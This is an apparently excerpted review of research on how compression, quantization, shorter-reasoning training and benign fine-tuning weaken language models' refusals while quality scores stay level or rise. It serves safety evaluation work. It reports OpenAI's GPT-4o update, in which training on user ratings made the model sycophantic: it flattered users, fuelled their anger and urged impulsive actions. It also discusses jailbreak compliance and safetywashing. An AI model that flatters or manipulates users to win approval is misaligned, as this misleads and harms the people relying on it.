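Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which is slow and expensive. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested 21 attempts to make six such models reason more briefly. The models are DeepScaleR-1.5B, DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B, and QwQ-32B.

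Some of the methods involve no training. BeConcise only adds "Be concise." to the model's instructions, and merging combines the weights of existing models by arithmetic. The study also classifies TokenSkip, which removes tokens from the chain of thought, as training-free.

The other methods train the model. L1 and Thinkless use reinforcement learning, and VeriThinker trains the model to check answers. O1-Pruner fine-tunes the model to shorten its reasoning and, despite its name, does not prune weights. Zeng and colleagues' own method uses direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer is both shorter and better.

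The table gives results in percent for the two models with the largest safety losses. The HarmBench column is the share of replies to 400 harmful requests that the classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled safe. AgentHarm measures how much of a set of harmful multi-step tasks the model completes, so lower is safer. MMLU-ProX is a harder version of MMLU in 29 languages.

| Model and method | Trained? | HarmBench, safe replies | AgentHarm, completion | MMLU-ProX accuracy |
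|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | – | 68.8 | 55.5 | 65.9 |
| L1-Exact | yes | 58.8 | 61.7 | 68.2 |
| L1-Max | yes | 58.0 | 61.3 | 67.2 |
| DPO | yes | 65.0 | 55.4 | 65.6 |
| BeConcise | no | 63.0 | 52.0 | 69.0 |
| TokenSkip | no | 65.3 | 54.3 | 60.3 |
| QwQ-32B, original | – | 64.2 | – | 61.3 |
| O1-Pruner | yes | 54.2 | – | 69.0 |

The three trained versions that lost at least 10 points of safety all gained accuracy. Across all 21 versions, rejecting any whose MMLU-ProX accuracy fell by more than 2 points would have been counterproductive as a safety check. This rule would have rejected five versions, none of which lost more than 3.5 points on HarmBench, and accepted all seven that lost at least 5 points. Three of those seven are merged models, which gained about 25 points of accuracy and lost 7 to 9.5 points of safety without any new training.

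Zeng and colleagues suggest that training may overwrite the parts of the model that support safe behaviour, or that a shorter chain of reasoning may leave less room to consider potential harm. Length alone cannot explain the results. On HarmBench, TokenSkip and L1-Max both cut Qwen3-8B's output from 682 tokens to about 500, but TokenSkip lowered safety by 3.5 points and L1-Max by 10.8. BeConcise lowered it by 5.8 points even though replies grew to an average of 880 tokens.

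There is less evidence about ordinary benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues treat MMLU-ProX as a test of robustness across languages and report the usual maths scores only for DPO. DPO barely changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (94.5 percent before and 94.8 percent after), while safety fell by 3.8 points. With 400 prompts, a fall that small could be due to chance, although a 10-point fall is unlikely to be. Llama Guard agreed with human labels on 90 percent of 513 sampled replies, but the published totals combine original and shortened models, so readers cannot tell whether Llama Guard's error rate differed between the two.

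The study also illustrates the danger of combining safety and cost in one number. Its efficiency score is

E = (S / S₀)² · √(L₀ / L)

where S is the benchmark score, L is the average output length, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. A value above 1 counts as a net benefit. For QwQ-32B on HarmBench, O1-Pruner cut the average output from 1,718 to 847 tokens, so E = (54.2/64.2)² · √(1,718/847), or just over 1. By this score, the shorter output more than makes up for the loss of 10 points of safety.

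### Fine-tuning on harmless data

People can remove a model's safeguards on purpose by training it on harmful examples. Harmless examples can weaken them too, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models on one pass through Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers, and had GPT-4 judge the replies to harmful requests. The share of harmful replies rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent in Llama-2-7b-Chat.

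Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each run used only 1,600 examples, and most runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points.

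The type of training data strongly affected how often models complied with harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7 percent of them. After LoRA training on general or coding instructions it complied with 34 to 59 percent, but after training on GSM8K or medical exam questions it complied with at most 1.4 percent. The main exception was OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised compliance by 23 to 35 percentage points.

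*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which Cao and colleagues found no loss. Differences in procedure may explain the conflict, since Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup could alter safety results considerably. Even the random seed can matter. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B three times on the same coding dataset, and the three versions complied with 10, 13 and 36 percent of harmful requests. A team that retrains a model the same way therefore can't rely on the previous run's safety test.

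Cao and colleagues also looked at what had changed inside the models. They trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured how well the two groups remained separated:

d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / standard deviation

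retention = d′ in the fine-tuned model / d′ in the original

At the last token of the user's request, retention was close to 1 in every version, including those that complied with most harmful requests. At the last token before the reply begins, median retention was 0.38 in the versions whose refusals had weakened and 0.87 in the others. Information that a request was harmful was still present, but it had become weaker at the point where the model starts its answer. A test of factual knowledge would probably not detect this change, although Cao and colleagues report no task scores that could confirm this.

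The probe could serve as a warning sign, because it needs no written replies. Within each model, versions with lower retention at the last token before the reply tended to show a larger rise in compliance, with rank correlations between −0.69 and −0.93. The probe performed much better than Banterhearts' internal probes did on quantized models. However, no single threshold would work for every model. Retention was at least 0.57 in versions of Qwen3-32B that had become 11 to 20 points more compliant, but 0.50 or less in five versions of Gemma-3-12B whose compliance had risen by at most 8 points. A team would first have to run safety tests on several fine-tuned versions of its own model to learn what a low value means.

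### Task scores before and after fine-tuning

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, measured task accuracy and safety. They used LoRA to train four models on each of four tasks: GSM8K, harder science questions, ARC, and BoolQ, which asks true-or-false questions about a passage. They then gave each model 1,840 harmful prompts and had Llama Guard 3 label the replies. The table gives the change in accuracy followed by the change in harmful replies, both in percentage points.

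| Training task | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +26.1 / +1.8 | +22.5 / +1.8 | +15.1 / −18.6 | +32.4 / +0.2 |
| Science | +29.3 / +1.4 | +26.0 / −1.5 | +45.8 / −12.9 | +54.0 / −1.1 |
| ARC | +49.4 / +1.3 | +9.3 / +1.4 | +8.7 / +21.7 | +4.6 / +29.0 |
| BoolQ | +45.2 / +7.8 | +18.8 / +2.7 | +2.9 / −21.8 | +4.1 / +0.3 |

Accuracy on the trained task rose in all 16 cases, so every model would have passed a quality check based on it. Harmful replies became more common in 11 cases and less common in 5.

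The two largest increases, in the Qwen models trained on ARC, come mostly from errors in the safety test rather than hidden dangers. Training on ARC taught the models to answer with a single letter, and they often answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Training on BoolQ caused a similar problem. When asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder, one model replied only "FALSE", which Llama Guard also labelled unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the replies under a separate model to help identify incoherent text before trusting its safety labels.

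On GSM8K and the science questions, which call for written explanations, the rate of harmful replies never rose by more than 1.8 points. Accuracy therefore improved without a large, confirmed loss of safety. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that training on specific tasks usually does little damage. Training on general instruction data does much more, but it has no standard accuracy score, so the studies with the clearest safety losses lack the task scores needed to test a quality gate.

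Over five passes through the training data, accuracy generally kept rising, while harmful replies usually increased in the first one or two passes and then declined. The correlation between accuracy and safety therefore tended to be negative early in training and positive later, so the result depends on which checkpoints a team compares.

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, give a clearer example of a task score improving while safety declined, although the decline was modest. They trained Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, to write one-sentence news summaries. Its ROUGE-L score rose by 8.2 points, partly because the summaries became shorter. The share of Korean replies to harmful prompts flagged by a safety classifier also rose by 4.5 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.9 to 7.2).

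This model would have passed a check of summary quality but might have failed one of general quality. Its score fell by 0.45 on a separate test of general instructions, which another language model scored from 1 to 7. A team that checks a fine-tuned model only on the task it was trained for may miss broader damage.

When Nikkumbh and colleagues trained the same model on general instructions, the share of Korean replies flagged by the classifier rose from 5.2 to 17.9 percent, while English showed no detectable change. The rise was about as large when the training data contained no Korean. Three Korean readers from outside the team confirmed an increase, but it was only about 40 to 75 percent as large as the classifier's. One of the researchers had also read samples and found no increase. The classifier also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the Korean replies to harmless prompts, so it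 was probably reacting partly to a change in style. Nobody has read the summarisation model's replies, and its smaller rise may be overstated in the same way.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

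OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the evidence that had favoured release. Offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat performance, personality and overall usefulness generally looked good. So did A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. These tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use.

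Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had not told its testers to look for sycophancy. Its release process included no test for sycophancy and did not yet incorporate its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B tests had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

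The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, and OpenAI says such feedback can favour agreeable replies. In its early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because the training rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up, the A/B test was not an independent check on it. Good ratings from users would show that the training had worked, but not that the replies were good for them.

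OpenAI published no scores, so readers cannot tell how much of the problem came from the ratings. The account also does not cover whether refusals changed. It still shows that a model can pass tests of ability, user satisfaction and misuse while becoming worse in a way that none of them measures.

OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- Problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality can block a release, even when A/B tests look good.
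- Tests for sycophancy become part of the process.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers, who can give direct feedback.

### Which quality signals were also targets

The cases differ in how closely the training objective matched the signal that people later used to judge quality.

| Case | Training objective | Quality signal | Was the signal a target? |
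|---|---|---|---|
| BeConcise, merging | none | MMLU-ProX accuracy | no |
| L1, O1-Pruner | control of reasoning length | MMLU-ProX accuracy | no |
| Fine-tuning on GSM8K, science, ARC or BoolQ | correct answers | accuracy on new questions of the same kind | yes |
| Fine-tuning on news summaries | matching example summaries | ROUGE-L | indirectly |
| GPT-4o update | several rewards, including user ratings | user ratings and other A/B results | partly |

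MMLU-ProX was a poor proxy for safety in the brief-reasoning study, since it failed to reveal the safety losses. Optimization did not cause this failure, because nobody trained the models to score well on the benchmark.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues raised models' accuracy through training, then chose the most accurate of 20 checkpoints for each model and task, as a team would in practice. They also tested SafeLoRA, a variant that adjusts the finished weight changes to preserve safety. Among the SafeLoRA versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on science questions, the most accurate scored 69.9 percent and gave harmful replies to 6.7 percent of the prompts. The safest scored 67.7 percent and gave harmful replies to 3.3 percent. Choosing by accuracy alone would have gained about 2 points and doubled the rate of harmful replies.

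The GPT-4o update comes closest to the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because training on user ratings may have raised those ratings by making replies more agreeable instead of more useful. To measure that effect, OpenAI would need to compare how sycophantic the same model is when trained with and without the ratings, but it has published no such comparison.

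## What quality measurements do predict

Quality scores did not reveal serious losses of safety in several of the experiments above, but they predict other quality scores much better. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways and found that the same short-answer abilities nearly always failed first. A team can therefore test a compressed model on a few tasks and estimate its accuracy on others.

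### A shared order of loss

Wang and Bagci damaged the eight models, which have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, zeroing some of them, silencing internal units and removing whole layers. The other three were the compression methods Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. At each level of damage, they tested the models on 16 tasks, from sums and capital cities to ARC-Challenge and parts of MMLU.

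Guessing earns 25 percent on a four-option test but almost nothing on a written sum, so the researchers rescaled every score:

c = (accuracy after damage − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

A model that falls from 85 to 55 percent on a four-option test has c = 30/60, or 0.5. The rescaled scores roughly follow

c ≈ exp(−n · h)

where h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the fragility of the task.

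Suppose a model originally scores 85 percent on each of three four-option tests, whose fragilities are 0.5, 1 and 2. After compression, a team runs only the middle test and gets 61 percent. That gives c = 36/60, or 0.60, so h ≈ 0.51. The formula predicts that the model keeps exp(−0.255), or 77 percent, of its ability on the least fragile test and exp(−1.02), or 36 percent, on the most fragile. Its accuracy on those tests would be 71 and 47 percent. A team that assumed equal losses would have expected 61 percent on both.

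The method works because a task's fragility depends little on the kind of damage. Within a model, the median correlation was 0.90 between fragilities under two kinds of random damage, and 0.875 between fragilities under random damage and under compression. Wang and Bagci estimated h for each compressed model from four calibration tasks (copying a word and three multiple-choice tests), then predicted the model's accuracy on the other twelve. The table gives the median error, with its range across the three compression methods.

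| Where the fragilities came from | Error in predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same model under random damage | 11.0–11.8 points |
| Models from other families | 11.7–12.5 points |
| Equal losses assumed for every task | 20.0–21.3 points |

The forecast errors in the first two rows are about as large as the difference between two runs of the same random damage, which was 11.7 points. That is far too large for a quality gate with a margin of 2 or 5 points. The forecasts are more useful for deciding which abilities to test first.

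This test included only models that had lost at least a tenth of their ability, so most were also in worse condition than a model a team would normally release. Among models that kept at least 85 percent of their ability, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.55 to 0.65.

### Answer margins

The order in which a modified model loses correct answers depends partly on how strongly the original model prefers them. The *answer margin* is the log probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong option. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the margin is log 3, or about 1.1. If it gives them 0.42 and 0.38, the margin is only about 0.1, and a small disturbance can make the wrong option more probable.

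Tasks with larger average margins survived more damage in every model, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.73. The margin predicted fragility better than the original accuracy did in six of seven models. Fragility fell with roughly the square of the margin, so a task with twice the margin would be about a quarter as fragile. This would be expected if damage acts like random noise on the scores and h grows with the variance of that noise.

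Answer format also affects what an ARC or MMLU score can show. Models held up best when they only had to rank the given options. Under random damage, writing the bare answer was typically 1.5 times as fragile as ranking, and putting the answer in a simple JSON template was 2.5 times as fragile. At a damage level where a model keeps 60 percent of its ranking ability, the formula gives 46 percent for bare answers and 28 percent for JSON. A gate based on ranked options can therefore understate the damage to written output.

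### Where the forecasts fail

GPTQ is the main exception among the compression methods. The order in which tasks failed under GPTQ had a median correlation of 0.095 between models, compared with 0.92 for Wanda and 0.93 for SparseGPT. Within each model, tasks still failed under GPTQ in roughly their usual order. The low correlation may be partly noise, because it comes from six pairs of models with only three or four GPTQ settings each.

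Long answers were less predictable as well. Wang and Bagci gave four models tasks in mathematical reasoning, coding, instruction following and function calling, and compared each task's rank under random noise with its rank under Wanda. Only 10 of the 16 task-model combinations stayed within 25 percentile points of their original rank, below the threshold of 12 that the researchers had set.

None of the 16 short tasks or the four long ones measures refusal. A refusal is also a written reply with no fixed options to rank, so it is more like the long tasks, where the forecasts were weakest.

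Perplexity did worse than the calibration tasks. In a separate test, Wang and Bagci fitted a rule on seven models that converted a rise in perplexity into a loss of accuracy, and applied it to the eighth. They scored the rule by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the rule) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

The rule scored −0.88, which is much worse than guessing the average. A rule based on KL divergence, which measures how far a model's predictions have moved, scored −0.15. The same rise in perplexity can accompany a large loss of ability in one model and a small one in another, just as it accompanied very different losses of refusal in the attention-cache study.

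The benchmark matters even when the compression methods are similar. Mingxue Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, studied low-rank compression in the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. The correlation between perplexity and accuracy was 0.77 on HellaSwag but only 0.20 on BoolQ. Xu could often predict accuracy better from the weights themselves, by multiplying the share of parameters kept by the *stable rank*:

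stable rank = Σσᵢ² / σ₁²

The σᵢ are the strengths of the directions in a table of weights, and σ₁ is the largest. Strengths of 2, 1 and 1 give (4 + 1 + 1)/4, or 1.5. A low value means that a few directions carry most of the content, so removing the others should do little harm. The best of many combinations of formula, method and layer type gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual loss. With all layer types taken together, the best formula for each of the four methods reached between 0.28 and 0.77. Xu's six accuracy benchmarks include both ARC sets but no test of refusal.

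### Answers that change while accuracy stays level

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* proposed two finer measures for compressed models, KL divergence and *flips*. A flip here is an answer that changes from right to wrong or the reverse, whereas Felicio used the word for a change in the most likely next token. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2 percent of the original while up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped.

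Gains and losses can nearly balance because models usually have smaller margins on questions they get wrong, so they change those answers more often. In one 4-bit build of Llama2-70b, 5.0 percent of the originally correct answers changed, compared with 13.2 percent of the incorrect ones. At these rates, a model that originally got 600 of 1,000 questions right would change 30 right answers and about 53 wrong ones. Some of the changed wrong answers would still be wrong, but if between a third and a half became right, the model would gain 18 to 26 correct answers. Accuracy would fall by about 1 point, although some 50 answers would have switched between right and wrong.

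KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.98 with flips on MMLU. Felicio explains that a small disturbance changes token choices in proportion to its strength but raises KL divergence in proportion to the square of its strength, so four times the divergence means only about twice as many changed tokens. Comparisons are most reliable within one model and one set of texts, where ranking two compressed copies by KL divergence gave the wrong order 0.2 percent of the time. Across different models and texts, the order was wrong 10.8 percent of the time.

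Neither study measured refusal. Counting flips on MMLU measures only changes in MMLU answers, but a team can easily count flips on harmful requests as well. ConditionalFlip in the attention-cache study is a one-sided version of that count.

### Predicting which answers will flip

Margins can also help predict which individual answers will change. In one of the two decision models that Blagojevich and Sunderland tested, the original version gave its preferred answer a probability below 0.7 on 16 percent of questions. Those questions accounted for 86 to 100 percent of the flips, depending on the quantized build.

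*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) turns this into a formula for reward models, which score replies so that software can rank them. If m is the original margin between two replies and quantization adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, then

probability of a flip = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin equal to σ gives a 16 percent chance of a flip, and a margin twice as large gives 2.3 percent. In 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 89 percent of flips occurred where the margin was below 2σ. The formula did less well for chat models acting as judges. For a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B it predicted flips in 23.6 percent of decisions, and the actual figure was 37.6 percent.

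Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a different rule, which *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes and tests:

m′ ≈ c · m + b

Here m′ is the margin after quantization, and c is usually below 1, so margins shrink. If c = 0.8 and b = −0.3, a margin of 3 shrinks to 2.1 and the answer stays the same, while a margin of 0.3 becomes −0.06 and the answer flips. A flip needs a negative offset b or noise around the rule, because shrinkage alone leaves a positive margin positive. Wu and colleagues report that the rule predicts flip rates in 16 language models. *Sirius-Tiamat* tested a small model that picks an option in a single pass, and the rule predicted its flip rates on new items to within 1.3 points.

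Kaya describes a direct test of refusal by Razan and Shivam (2026), who measured the margin between refusing and complying at the first token of the reply. The refusals that broke under 4-bit quantization were those with the smallest margins in the original model, but a prediction based on random noise underestimated how many would break. For bias, *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, the conference version of Hua, Lotfi and Chen's study, adds an intervention using preference optimization to test whether uncertainty causes answers to flip, and concludes that it does.

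Margins on harmful requests may therefore show which refusals are at risk, but not whether the overall refusal rate will rise or fall. Felicio found that compression pushed small margins down about as often as up, and in Kaya's experiment the direction of the shift depended on the exact pattern of the rounding error. These margins are also a safety measurement, because a team has to run the model on harmful requests to get them and cannot infer how firmly it refuses such requests from its margins on ARC questions.

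The original model's mistakes may also help predict those of the modified model. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) examined agents that choose software tools and found that quantization mostly made existing errors more frequent. Only 0.18 percent of the failures were new. Gemma-4 already tended to invent plausible but nonexistent tools, and quantization strengthened that tendency. This study did not test refusal either.

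### Quantization and sampling temperature

A quality gate will often be correct simply because most ordinary 4-bit builds stay about as safe as the original. The best evidence is from Prasad and Pal, who tested nine models from six families at 16, 8 and 4 bits and had a panel of six models judge about 322,000 replies. 4-bit quantization left the attack success rate unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models, and the clearest loss of safety was in SmolLM3-3B. Their 4-bit builds used AWQ, a format in which Kadadekar found some of the largest losses of refusal, so the format alone cannot explain those losses. Kaya also found no significant shift in Q4_K_M builds of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, although other 4-bit builds of both models had shifted.

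However, a rule that accepted all nine of Prasad and Pal's 4-bit builds without testing would have been right about at least seven. A quality gate improves on that rule only if it rejects builds like SmolLM3-3B's. Prasad and Pal suggest that 4-bit quantization is reasonable for strongly aligned models, because the damage was concentrated in the model with the weakest safeguards. But strong initial refusal does not guarantee safety after conversion. The Llama-3.2-1B that lost the most refusals in Kadadekar's experiment had originally refused 94 percent of harmful requests.

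Prasad and Pal found a larger risk in the *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. At a temperature T above 0, it picks each token with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the model's probability for that token. If a model gives refusal a probability of 0.9 and compliance 0.1, it always refuses at temperature 0, refuses 98.8 percent of the time at 0.5, and 90 percent at 1.

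Temperature can make individual decisions unstable without changing the average. Suppose a model at temperature 1 has a 90 percent chance of refusing each of 50 prompts and a 10 percent chance of refusing each of another 50. The expected refusal rate is 50 percent at both temperature 0 and temperature 1, but two runs at temperature 1 will produce different decisions on about 18 of the 100 prompts. In Prasad and Pal's vulnerable models, the measure of unstable decisions reached 53 percent at temperature 1, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Lower precision and higher temperature together usually did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

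*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found the same pattern without quantization. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate at which safety decisions flipped rose from 5.1 percent at temperature 0 to 23.6 percent at temperature 1. Yet average compliance across the four models tested was lowest at temperature 1, possibly because more replies were incoherent. A team that tests a quantized model at temperature 0 and releases it at temperature 1 has therefore not tested a change that may matter more than the quantization.

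### Safety scores that track ability across models

Another argument for quality metrics is that more capable models often score better on safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this in about 26 chat models. They combined twelve ability tests, including ARC-Challenge and MMLU, into one capability score, then computed its rank correlation with each safety benchmark. A positive correlation in the table means that more capable models tended to score as safer.

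| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising everyday moral considerations) | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.81 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |

The strong positive correlations are for tests that depend heavily on knowledge, like the truthfulness and ethics tests whose scores tracked performance in von Rad and colleagues' compressed models. Resistance to jailbreaks, which is closer to refusal, did not improve with capability. Ren and colleagues warn that the high correlations could allow a developer to present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

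Even a strong correlation between two benchmark scores across models is weak evidence that the scores will change together when one model is modified. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 percent on ARC and 45, 60 and 75 percent on a truthfulness test. Their scores differ because of their size and training, and each extra point on ARC goes with 0.75 points of truthfulness. A team then compresses the third model, and the copy scores 79 percent on ARC but only 65 percent on truthfulness. The correlation across all four is still about 0.95, but a prediction based on the original three would be that the copy loses less than 1 point of truthfulness, and it lost 10.

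Ren and colleagues give a real example of a measure whose meaning depends on the comparison. The *Brier score* measures how far a model's stated confidence is from the outcome, and lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence q and is right a share p of the time,

Brier score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part of the Brier score measures calibration, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy, and the second depends only on accuracy. A model that is 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time scores 0.09, while one that is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference comes entirely from accuracy. But if the first model's confidence drops to 70 percent while its accuracy stays at 90, its score rises to 0.13 because its calibration got worse. Good Brier scores correlated with accuracy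 at 0.96 across the chat models, but accuracy alone would not have shown a change in calibration like this one.

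## What the cases have in common and where they disagree

The table lists the main cases, with the clearest effect and the main weakness of each.

| Case | Modification | Proxy | Safety measure | Clearest effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ | BERTScore | refusals | −68 points by keywords, −44 by a judge, with BERTScore up 8.5 | software changed along with format |
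| Xu and colleagues | 2- to 8-bit attention cache | perplexity | lost refusals | Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals with perplexity up 3% | new refusals nearly cancelled the losses |
| Von Rad and colleagues | pruning, quantization, distillation | ARC, MMLU | refusal of harmful requests | −51 points with MMLU down 0.5 | only two original models |
| Rath and Maliakkal | 3- to 8-bit weights | perplexity | BBQ | 5.6% new biases with perplexity up 2.8% | counts changes in one direction |
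| Kennedy and Kennedy | low-rank compression | perplexity, MMLU, output similarity | invented steps | 1.73 extra steps per query with perplexity up 7% | only one model passed every check |
| Kaya | 4-bit weights | likelihood | harmful compliance | +6.2 points in one model, −10.3 in another | three small models, no task benchmark |
| Abbas and colleagues | NF4 and 8-bit weights | multiple-choice accuracy | refusals, harmful compliance | refusals −3.6 points on average | assumes that labelling errors do not vary with precision |
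| Zeng and colleagues | training for shorter reasoning | MMLU-ProX | HarmBench | −10 points with accuracy up 7.7 | few ordinary benchmarks |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o update | evaluations, user ratings | sycophancy | OpenAI withdrew the update | no published scores |

### Severe and mild damage

In most of the compression results, quality and safety decline together when the damage is severe but diverge when it is mild. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a general model of this pattern, in which a metric and a goal both depend on a shared cause but are uncorrelated among cases where that cause is equally strong. In compression, the shared cause is the overall damage to the model.

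Suppose that a build's loss of quality and its loss of refusals each equal the damage X plus independent noise with variance σ². Their correlation is then

r = Var(X) / (Var(X) + σ²)

If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points and the damage across builds has a standard deviation of 10, r is 100/109, or 0.92. If a quality gate then removes the badly damaged builds, and the damage to the rest has a standard deviation of only 1 point, r among them is 1/10. The score that identified the ruined builds is therefore little help in choosing which sound build to release.

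Several results depend largely on the more heavily degraded models. Nikolić and colleagues found that KL divergence tracked benchmark scores across all their quantized builds, but hardly at all among those that kept 99 percent of the original's score. In Kadadekar's data, the pooled correlation between BERTScore and refusal falls from +0.12 to −0.20 when the severe Q2_K builds are excluded. In the attention-cache study, eleven of the sixteen large losses came from 2-bit caches.

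The model predicts small, scattered changes in refusal among mildly damaged builds, so it cannot explain a build whose refusal drops 44 points while its quality score rises. It also doesn't apply to fine-tuning, where training raises the quality score and there may be no general damage linking that score to refusal.

### The same models in different studies

Llama-3.2-1B lost 62 points of refusal under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ in Kadadekar's tests. Abbas and colleagues found almost no change in the same model under NF4, also a 4-bit format. Its refusal rate fell by 0.4 points, and only about four of 520 labels changed. The two experiments differ in four ways:

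| | Kadadekar | Abbas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Format | AWQ, GPTQ | NF4 |
| Software | original in Ollama, builds in Transformers | original and build in Transformers |
| Prompts | 100 from AdvBench, 120 jailbreaks | 520 from AdvBench |
| Detector | keywords, Gemma 3 judge | corrected keywords, WildGuard |

**Detector.** The GPTQ loss is 44 points when measured with Kadadekar's judge and 68 with the other detector, so about a third of the larger figure depends on the choice of detector. The difference was greater for Mistral-7B at Q4_K_M, where the two detectors gave refusal rates 65 points apart, more than most of the compression effects in these studies.

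The choice of prompts could explain much of the remaining disagreement. By the judge's labels, the GPTQ build lost about 97 refusals, fewer than the number of jailbreak prompts. Nearly all of those losses could therefore have been on jailbreak prompts, with the build still refusing almost every AdvBench request. The keyword labels contradict this, showing at least 30 lost refusals on AdvBench, but they are less reliable. A model card hosted by FriendliAI reports that one of Kadadekar's AWQ builds refused 91.0 percent of AdvBench requests, according to the judge.

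NF4 also had larger effects on less clear-cut prompts. On safe requests that merely sound dangerous, Llama-3.2-1B refused 5.2 percentage points more often and Qwen2.5-1.5B 15.2 points less often, although both models' refusal rates on AdvBench changed by less than a point. In the attention-cache study, the effect also varied with the type of prompt. Mistral-7B's 4-bit cache flipped 15.2 percent of refusals on AdvBench but none in conversations where the user worked up to a harmful request over several turns. Qwen-2.5-7B's flipped 75 percent in those conversations.

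**Software.** Kaya ran a control that Kadadekar's study lacks, comparing unquantized models in two programs, mlx-lm and llama.cpp. Compliance differed by at most 2.5 points, which was not significant. A change of program alone is therefore unlikely to have caused a 44-point loss, but a change in prompt formatting could have. Kaya ruled out formatting differences by sending both programs the same tokens, which required holding constant the date that Llama's standard prompt template inserts.

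**Format.** Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, from Kadadekar's research programme, concludes that AWQ and GPTQ "destroy safety alignment broadly". Other studies of the same formats don't support so general a claim. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-7B lost about 14 and 19 points of refusal by keywords, while von Rad and colleagues' builds of that model lost no more than about 3. The results for Llama-3.2-3B differ even in direction:

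| Format | Kadadekar: change in refusal, by the judge | Kaya: change in compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | −22.7 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | −21.8 | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | no loss | +2.5, not significant |
| mlx-lm default 4-bit | not tested | −10.3 |

Different programs implement the AWQ and GPTQ methods differently. Kadadekar used AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ, while Kaya used the versions in mlx-lm, so the rounding errors were probably different. An implementation can also fail, as when Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B had a perplexity about 11,000 times the original's. Q4_K_M is the only format in the table that both researchers ran in llama.cpp (which Ollama uses internally), and it is also the one on which their results agree.

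A model can also refuse less and comply less at the same time. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful prompts and complies with 40, while its compressed version refuses 50, complies with 30 and gives useless answers to the other 20. Kadadekar's measure would show a loss of safety and Kaya's would show a gain.

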